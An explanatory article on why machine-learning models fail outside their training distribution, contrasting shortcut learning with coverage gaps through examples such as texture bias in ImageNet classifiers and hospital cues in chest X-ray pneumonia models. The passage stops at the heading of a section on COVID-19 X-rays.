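# Shortcut learning and coverage gaps as causes of failure outside the training distribution

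## Two ways a model fails outside its training data

A machine-learning model can fail on unfamiliar inputs for either of two reasons. It may have learned a shortcut, a cue that gave right answers throughout training but later stops doing so. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cows almost only in pastures can end up detecting grass, and then it misses a cow on a beach. Or the training data may have a coverage gap, meaning that it held few or no examples of the kind of input the model now receives, as when a system trained to recognise animals in daytime photographs is used at night. Both failures give the user a wrong answer to an unusual input, but they need different repairs. Adding photographs of cows in pastures will not stop a model from detecting grass, and a technique for suppressing misleading cues cannot supply the missing night scenes.

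### Ordinary training and its assumption

Developers train most classifiers by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They collect $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$, choose a loss function $L$ that penalises wrong outputs, and adjust the model $f$ until the average loss is small:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Developers want a model to have a small average loss on inputs it has not yet seen. Inferring this from a small average loss on the training data requires assuming that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). In practice, developers shuffle one collection of data and set part of it aside for testing, which makes the assumption true for the test, but it may not hold elsewhere.

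The average training loss does not measure how a model reaches its answers, so the model may use any feature that lowers it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as partly responsible for spurious correlations, which are statistical links that hold in the training data but are not part of the task. According to the paper, neither greater scale nor naive fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) easily fixes the problem.

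Test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different distribution than the training data. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) uses the term more strictly, for inputs that the training distribution could never produce. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting OOD inputs uses the term for new classes of object rather than changes in appearance. Both usages exclude some failures caused by shortcuts. Suppose nine in ten training images of one digit are red and one in ten is green, and the test set reverses the proportions. The training distribution could have produced every test image, and no class is new, but a model that classifies by colour will get most of them wrong.

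No method can handle every possible shift, because a test environment could label inputs arbitrarily. Any claim about out-of-distribution performance therefore depends on an assumption about what will not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, classifies shifts by what stays stable. Covariate shift, for example, changes the mix of inputs but not the relation between inputs and labels, while concept shift changes that relation.

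### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of shortcuts, which sorts decision rules into nested classes. The widest class contains every possible rule, including useless ones. A narrower class contains the rules that fit the training data, some of which overfit and fail on new data of the same kind. A still narrower class contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. One of these is the intended solution, which still works when the data change. The others are shortcuts, which pass the i.i.d. test but fail an OOD one.

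Their toy example shows how little an ordinary test reveals. They trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit such data: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to random guessing, so it had learned location. People would expect shape, the intended feature, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over location. The choice came from the network's inductive bias, whatever in its architecture and training method makes it settle on one fitting rule over another. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional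 network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut. (Why training favours some cues over others is a matter for the Waterbirds experiments.)

An older name for shortcut learning is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture. Hans answered 89 per cent of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not.

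A cue outside the intended features is not harmful in itself. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) cite recent experiments in which ERM did better on OOD data when it used all the available variables rather than only the causal ones. They attribute this to hidden confounders, which are unobserved factors that influence several of the variables at once. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the change the model will face. For example, grass is a reliable cue for cows if the cows never leave the field.

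### Coverage gaps

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) provides the most useful vocabulary for the other cause. The paper describes each input by a set of attributes, one of which is the label, and compares the training data with a test set in which all attribute values are equally common and independent of each other. In one of its running examples, the images show coloured shapes and the task is to name the shape.

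Wiles and colleagues use "spurious correlation" for cases where two attributes go together in training but not in the test data, as when most training ellipses are blue and most training hearts are red. In low-data drift, a value $v$ of an attribute $a$ is much rarer in training than in the test data, $p_{\text{train}}(a=v) \ll p_{\text{test}}(a=v)$, as when training includes only a few red shapes. Unseen data shift is the limiting case, with $p_{\text{train}}(a=v)=0$ and $p_{\text{test}}(a=v)>0$. Wiles and colleagues also require training to contain at least two values of the attribute, since a model trained on only one colour cannot learn that colour is irrelevant.

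"No examples in training" can still mean three rather different things.

- An unseen value of an irrelevant attribute. The model has never met a red shape, but the task is to name shapes, and the shape is there in the image.
- An unseen combination of familiar parts. Training included red hearts and blue ellipses and never a red ellipse.
- Unseen content. The thing on which the answer depends is itself new: a triangle, for a model that knows only ellipses, hearts and squares, or a fact that occurs nowhere in a language model's training text.

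A model can in principle handle an unseen colour by ignoring colour, and an unseen combination by treating the parts separately and combining them correctly. With unseen content, it may have nothing to work from. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a paper on false statements by language models, separates this last problem from shortcuts by listing thin coverage of rare facts and spurious associations as different sources of error.

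Coverage gaps can still matter for models trained on a large share of the internet, especially gaps in combinations of attributes. *Contextures* (2025) argues that a pretraining set (the broad data a model sees first) is now so large that a test sample outside it is very unlikely, and that only changes in the proportions need study. This is plausible for single attribute values but much less so for combinations, because each added attribute multiplies their number. Ten attributes with ten values each make ten billion combinations, and no data set comes near to holding them all evenly.

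### Measuring the two shifts

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned the distinction into two numbers. They divide the features of an input into those that determine the label and the rest. Let $z$ stand for a value of the remaining, non-causal features, $p$ for its distribution in training and $q$ for its distribution in the test. Let $S$ be the set of values that occur in only one of the two data sets, and $T$ the set of values that occur in both. Then

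$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the training and test data has feature values that are absent from the other set. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the relationship between shared features and the label $y$ differs between the two sets. The square root in its definition gives little weight to features that are rare in either set. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, and their definitions assume that each label is equally frequent in training and test. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of a family of additive models, adopts the pair as a particularly useful way to classify shifts.

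A set of handwritten digits in two classes, half coloured red and half green, illustrates the formulas. In training, 90 per cent of the red digits belong to class A and 10 per cent to class B, with the reverse for green. In the test set these proportions are swapped, so only 10 per cent of the red digits belong to class A. Each colour has probability ½ in both sets, so the square root is ½. For each colour, the sum over labels is |0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9| = 1.6. Hence $D_{\text{cor}}$ = ½ × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.6) = 0.8. The test set has no new colours, so $D_{\text{div}}$ = 0.

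If the training set stays the same but every test digit is blue, red and green occur only in the training set and blue only in the test set, so $D_{\text{div}}$ = ½ × (½ + ½ + 1) = 1. $D_{\text{cor}}$ = 0 because the two sets share no colour.

Nobody has a list of the features in real images, so Ye and colleagues estimate diversity shift and correlation shift. They train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the example came from the training or the test data, which forces it to extract whatever features differ between them. They then estimate how densely each data set fills the space of extracted features. They count regions where one set has almost no examples toward diversity shift and the rest toward correlation shift, and approximate the integrals by random sampling. The estimate was 0.67 for the colour flip, where the exact value is 0.8, and 0.93 for the digits turned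 blue, where the exact value is 1. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, which is above the theoretical maximum. The estimates show which kind of shift dominates but are not very reliable beyond that.

Neither number covers unseen content, because Ye and colleagues assume that every value of the features that determine the label occurs in both data sets and has the same relation to the label in each. The definitions also cover only some unseen combinations. A red ellipse, where only the shape matters, counts as a correlation shift. But a command made of two familiar words whose joint meaning determines the right action falls outside the definitions, at least if one treats the whole command as the intended feature.

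Some experimental evidence suggests that the two shifts call for different treatment. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, no specialised algorithm consistently beat ERM on both shifts. Wiles and colleagues tested 19 methods and found that generating extra images with a learned model worked best against spurious correlation, while pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, worked best when some attribute values were rare. However, the ranking of methods changed from one data set to another.

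### Why the categories overlap

A shortcut usually persists because counterexamples, training examples in which the cue and the correct label disagree, are missing or rare. If Geirhos and colleagues had placed their stars and moons at random, location would not have predicted the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* states more generally that if the shortcut correlation is the same in every training environment, one cannot tell from the data that it is unstable. To that extent, most shortcuts involve a gap in the coverage of counterexamples.

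A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows what happens as counterexamples become rarer. Shape determines a two-way label, and colour agrees with the label with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ in the test. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.98, the share of counterexamples, in which colour and label disagree, falls from half of the training data to one in fifty. Training accuracy climbs towards 99 per cent and test accuracy drops to 14 per cent. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also includes the rate of counterexamples in its theory, as what a learner can exploit to avoid the spurious feature.

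More diverse training data can have a similar effect. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, to find an earlier occurrence of a trigger symbol and output the symbol that had followed it. The models tended to learn the answer's usual position when the trigger's position varied little in training, but as it varied more, they tended to learn the general rule, and accuracy outside the training distribution rose. The failure can correctly be described as either a positional shortcut or a lack of varied positions in the training data.

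The two causes overlap only partly. A model trained on evenly mixed red and green digits can fail on a blue one without having learned a shortcut. Missing counterexamples also do not guarantee a shortcut, since a convolutional network could have trained on the same stars and moons without learning location. The direction of the errors best separates the two causes, because a shortcut predicts which wrong answer the model will give, while a gap by itself does not. In the colour simulation, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so a score of 14 per cent means that the model was following colour to the wrong answer.

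### Four tests

The most direct test for a shortcut is to change the suspected cue, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the model uses the cue, but the test does not show whether it uses other cues too, or why training led it to use this one. A negative result rules out only the cue tested. Editing an input can also make it unusual, so a drop in accuracy alone might reflect a coverage gap that the experimenter created. Wrong answers that match the altered cue are stronger evidence of a shortcut. Results on one test set also may not hold on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tracked language models during fine-tuning and found that, after controlling for performance on familiar data, gains on one OOD test set were associated with gains on another for some pairs of test sets and with losses for others. The model's confidence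 cannot replace these tests, because a strong shortcut can produce confident, consistent errors, as *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* points out.

Researchers can check for coverage gaps by counting the relevant training examples. Ye and colleagues built a training set from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which hair colour is the label and gender the misleading cue. One part of it contains 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men, so counterexamples exist but are rare. A count of zero establishes a gap, but a low count is harder to interpret because nobody knows beforehand how many examples are enough. No count shows which rule the model learned. Counting also requires access to the training data and a workable definition of "relevant", which is easy to give for blond men but hard for, say, every paraphrase of a fact.

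A third test checks whether the network has learned the intended feature. The earlier layers of a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, and the output layer weights those numbers to produce an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) freeze the earlier layers and retrain only the output layer on a small set of data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If accuracy on counterexamples then jumps, the network had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight.

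In one experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture below, and the networks had to classify the lower picture. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks scored 0 per cent on worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and cue that a model handles worst. With a new output layer, they classified the lower picture with high accuracy if it showed digits or clothing. If it showed cars and trucks, which are far more complex than a 0 or a 1, they did so only when the original training had included some images whose top digit didn't match the label.

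Success in this test shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model had been using it. If the network started from pretrained weights, the information may date from that earlier training. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may never have learned the feature or may have encoded it in a form that a single layer cannot read. The test also requires balanced data, so somebody must already have identified the cue. A better score does not prove that the cue has lost its influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

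The last test adds small, controlled amounts of the missing kind of example to training. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) took language models that failed on a specially built "challenge" data set, fine-tuned them on a few examples from it, and measured accuracy on both the original and the challenge test. They distinguish three outcomes. If the gap between the two scores closes and the original score holds, the original training data lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model. If the original score falls, the two data sets conflict in some way.

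All three outcomes occurred. On two challenge sets that added an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true" to a sentence, one model needed only 100 examples, under 0.03 per cent of the size of its original training set, to close more than 90 per cent of the gap. On misspelled text, extra examples barely helped, though the results would have looked the same if the model had simply needed far more of them. On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model but lowered its performance on the original data. Three simple rules were enough to score above 80 per cent on that challenge set, so Liu and colleagues doubted that the model had learned any arithmetic, and it had probably learned a new shortcut from the added examples.

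That is one of the dose test's two main weaknesses. The other is that it cannot distinguish a missing counterexample from other missing material, because both count as a lack of variety in the original data. If a small dose is effective, that does suggest the model already had most of what it needed. To find out whether the model learned the task or just the quirks of the added examples, the experimenter needs another test set, built differently from the doses.

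## Texture and shape in ImageNet classifiers

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or elephant skin. For years the usual account had been that CNNs recognise objects by shape, with early layers finding edges and later layers assembling them into wheels and windows and finally into a car. That account did not fit evidence that networks could still classify pictures whose parts researchers had scrambled, and that they did badly on sketches, which keep an object's outline but not its surface. If the proposal is right, texture would be a shortcut that works on ordinary photographs, where cats have cat fur, and fails when the surface changes.

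### The cue-conflict test

Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture, but they had trained on neither, so a coverage gap could explain the errors. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made images in which shape and texture indicated different objects. They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, all of which four standard networks classified correctly. They combined these using style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin.

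Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 categories onto the 16. The resulting score, shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

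People scored 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that most of the later studies also use, scored 22.1 per cent, and the other three networks scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. Most of the networks' scored answers named the category of the texture, which is the kind of error expected from a network that relies on a shortcut. The result depended partly on how the images were made, because the networks' preference for texture was weaker when the researchers filled silhouettes with a texture from another category.

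### What stylised training repaired

To find out whether the architecture or the training data was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. In the new data set, Stylized-ImageNet, objects mostly keep their outlines, but texture no longer predicts the category. To check this, they used a network that can only process patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the correct category for 70 per cent of pictures when it was trained and tested on ImageNet, but for only 10 per cent when it was trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

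A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81 per cent, so the architecture does not prevent a network from relying on shape. In one set of tests, this network also did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on every distortion except blur, including noise and low contrast, although it had not trained on any of them. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to the network's use of shape, which noise disturbs less than it disturbs texture.

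But stylised training both makes texture useless as a cue and shows the network a much wider range of images. If the improvement comes from the variety, then the failure on distorted photographs was a coverage gap. Some of the original results suggest this. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, the network trained only on stylised images had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered the score to 69.3.

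In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations by training small networks on 20 ImageNet categories, with different kinds of altered image added to the training data. These included edge maps, which are line drawings that remove texture without adding a painted style, and blends of ordinary photographs with style-transferred edge maps. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy on corrupted photographs.

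| Images added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Blend of photographs and stylised edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs, but accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower than with ordinary training. Training on the blend gave the best accuracy but only a modest number of shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylised images help by adding variety, and that the greater shape bias is a by-product. This is good evidence that the failure on corrupted photographs was largely a coverage gap, even if the errors on cue-conflict images came from a shortcut. The two failures looked like a single problem because the same training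 set reduced both.

### Augmentation and the shape information already there

Like stylised paintings, augmentation can change the bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this practice of randomly altering training images to give the network more variety. Random cropping, a standard form, keeps only part of each image, sometimes as little as 8 per cent. Such a crop often loses the object's outline but keeps its texture. Replacing random crops with centre crops raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

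Other changes added to the effect. Training with random crops, colour distortion, blur and noise brought the shape bias to 36.1 per cent. Requiring each crop to keep at least 64 per cent of the picture raised it to 48.7 per cent, and stronger augmentation with longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent. Accuracy on sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent, because texture is useful for classifying them.

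Architecture made less difference. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 23.2 per cent for a ResNet-50 and 20.2 per cent for a version that replaced convolution with attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9 and 36.7 per cent. Convolutional networks could also learn shape well when the task required it. In one task, each picture showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter, and networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

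Networks that classified images by texture still contained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze two ImageNet-trained networks and trained a simple classifier to predict the shape category of cue-conflict images from their internal activity. It was correct 77.9 per cent of the time for AlexNet, an older network, and 66.2 per cent for ResNet-50, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. Shape was harder to predict from layers closer to the output, which suggests that the final layers discard some of this information.

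Mummadi and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retuned only its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, on stylised images. The number of answers that matched the object's shape rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network's filters had not changed, so they must already have been detecting shape, and the network had been giving it little weight. Last-layer retraining also relies on the possibility that a network has already learned useful features but gives them little weight. A low shape score on the cue-conflict test therefore shows only that the network usually classifies by texture when the two cues disagree. The network may still have learned shape, and may use it in ordinary photographs.

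### Objections to forcing a choice

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) use this distinction to criticise the test more broadly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that when cues conflict, one may determine the network's answer because it is more conspicuous in that image, even if the network depends on it less in normal use. They also object to the images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture, and it spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so evidence for the texture category fills more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

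Other studies support the criticism about the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) reports that shape bias rose in every model tested as the background texture became fainter. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as stylised training did. Much of the measured bias may therefore reflect how much of the image each cue covers.

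The shape bias score also doesn't show how often a network's answers match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8 per cent of its answers right by shape and 2 per cent by texture gets the same score as one with 80 and 20 per cent. When they let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks choose among all their categories, the first answer matched the shape in only 4 per cent of cases and the texture in 21 per cent, so most answers matched neither. The images are evidently still unfamiliar to these networks, even though they were meant to avoid the unfamiliarity of sketches and silhouettes.

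### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead measured how much accuracy falls when they weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and leave the others as intact as possible. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning the outlines of parts such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine surface detail but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names.

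The next table shows how much of its original accuracy each model kept. The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but a newer training recipe. ViT is a vision transformer, which applies attention to image patches, and CLIP ViT is one trained to match images with their captions.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
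| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50's performance by far the most, while smoothing the texture hurt it comparatively little. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The difference between the two ResNet-50s also supports the earlier finding that training matters a great deal, although EfficientNet, another convolutional network, remained very sensitive to local shape.

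Part of the disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues counted any pattern that repeats across an image as texture, so one of their original texture images was a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. A network that recognises small parts regardless of how they fit together could therefore score high for texture on Geirhos and colleagues' test and high for local shape on Burgert and colleagues' test.

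Shuffling also creates a coverage problem. It adds artificial straight edges throughout the picture, and a network may fail because its training images had no such edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this and add that some modern augmentation resembles their alterations. Cutout, for example, blanks out random squares during training. The modern networks may therefore have done better partly because their training images were more like the shuffled ones.

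How much a classifier relies on each cue depends on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five medical data sets and five sets of satellite or aerial images. Removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most of the medical sets, as expected for stained tissue and skin, but not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Smoothing texture reduced accuracy moderately on tissue and blood-cell images but little on retinas and skin lesions. It reduced accuracy substantially on all five satellite and aerial sets, where disrupting shape mattered less than it did for everyday photographs. Farmland and housing look like textures from above, so designers may want a classifier to rely on texture in these images.

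### Replies and newer models

The main weakness of the suppression method is that nobody knows whether the different alterations are equally severe. By the measures that Burgert and colleagues used, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They extracted a fixed set of simple features from clean pictures and computed $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

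$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. A value of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which weakens texture, than from warping, which distorts shape. This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

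Much of the reversal could come from the choice of alterations, which Jiang and colleagues also changed. They warped pictures instead of shuffling them, and used a plain blur that damages edges more than the earlier filter did. In their pilot test, before any matching by SDI, the blur did more harm than the warp to four of the five networks. Another limitation is that SDI measures how well their simple features separate the categories, which may not match how a trained network or a person separates them. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and features they used.

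Kim and colleagues built a new benchmark from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. They measured how highly a network ranks the right category when given each cue in a cleaner form. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 for texture preference, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Whether such networks prefer texture is still an open question in practice. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Girija (2026) assumes that convolutional networks have a strong texture bias and proposes a new architecture to suppress it. The safest reading is that standard ImageNet training produces networks that depend heavily on local detail, and that how much of this counts as texture depends on the test.

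Evidence suggests that larger vision models favour shape. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP trained on about two billion captioned images, and of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. On their benchmark, all of these models significantly preferred shape, but only one of the three OpenCLIP models did on the older cue-conflict images. In the suppression tests by Burgert and colleagues, CLIP was the model closest to people.

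The cause of the change is less clear. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that CLIP's joint training on images and text raises shape bias further, but not in convolutional networks. In the pilot test by Jiang and colleagues, a vision transformer with CLIP training kept 85 per cent of its accuracy under blur, compared with 73 per cent for one trained on ImageNet. CLIP's training adds captions and also uses a much wider range of pictures than ImageNet, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether the captions taught the model to use a better cue or the extra pictures filled gaps in its training data.

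## Hospital markers in chest X-rays and other Clever Hans cues

Texture belongs to the object that a network has to recognise, but in medical images networks can also pick up cues that have nothing to do with the patient's body, such as the metal token that technicians put in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right. Researchers often call these Clever Hans cues, after the horse that watched its questioner. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied an early medical example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*.

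### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai, 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

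They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. None of the test patients were in the training data.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
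|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed test set, but on images from either hospital alone, it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's images. Its high score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95 per cent of NIH images and 99.98 per cent of Mount Sinai images.

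Zech and colleagues got a good score, an AUC of 0.861, with a rule that used only the hospital and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient for pneumonia risk. At the overall pneumonia rates, about 92 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. For a rule with only two possible scores, AUC is the average of these two shares, or 0.86.

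More patients from the same hospitals would not have removed the cue. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds}(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{lungs, hospital}) = \frac{p(\text{lungs} \mid \text{pneumonia})}{p(\text{lungs} \mid \text{no pneumonia})} \times \text{odds}(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{hospital})$$

The last term is 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, at Mount Sinai and about 0.012 at NIH. The same shadow on the lung therefore implies odds of pneumonia about 43 times as high if the image comes from Mount Sinai, and ordinary training rewards a network for learning this. Doubling the number of patients doubles the counterexamples, such as NIH patients with pneumonia, but also all the other examples, so the network only gets a more precise estimate of a ratio that does not apply in Indiana. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* likewise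 warns that additional data do not necessarily help against shortcut learning.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied the share of those cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
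|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on new patients from the same two hospitals. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the researchers changed how useful the cue was while keeping the hospitals, the network and the amount of data the same. The lower scores in Indiana are weaker evidence of harm, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

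### A heat map and a copyright tag

Zech and colleagues had reason to suspect that the hospital was a cue, because they knew which one had produced each image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* how to find a cue without suspecting it beforehand. They compared two classifiers that did well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image statistically.

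For each photograph they made a heat map, a picture that shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's answer. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score for a category such as "horse" and works backwards through the classifier. At each step it divides the score among the inputs that produced it, until every pixel $p$ has a share $R_p$. The shares add up to the original score:

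$$\sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

The neural network's heat map for a photograph of a horse was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark, and neither the organisers of the PASCAL competition nor its participants noticed the watermarks for years. The test photographs had the tags too, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

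Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited photographs to remove or add the tag that the heat map had located. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely changed the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

### COVID-19 X-rays

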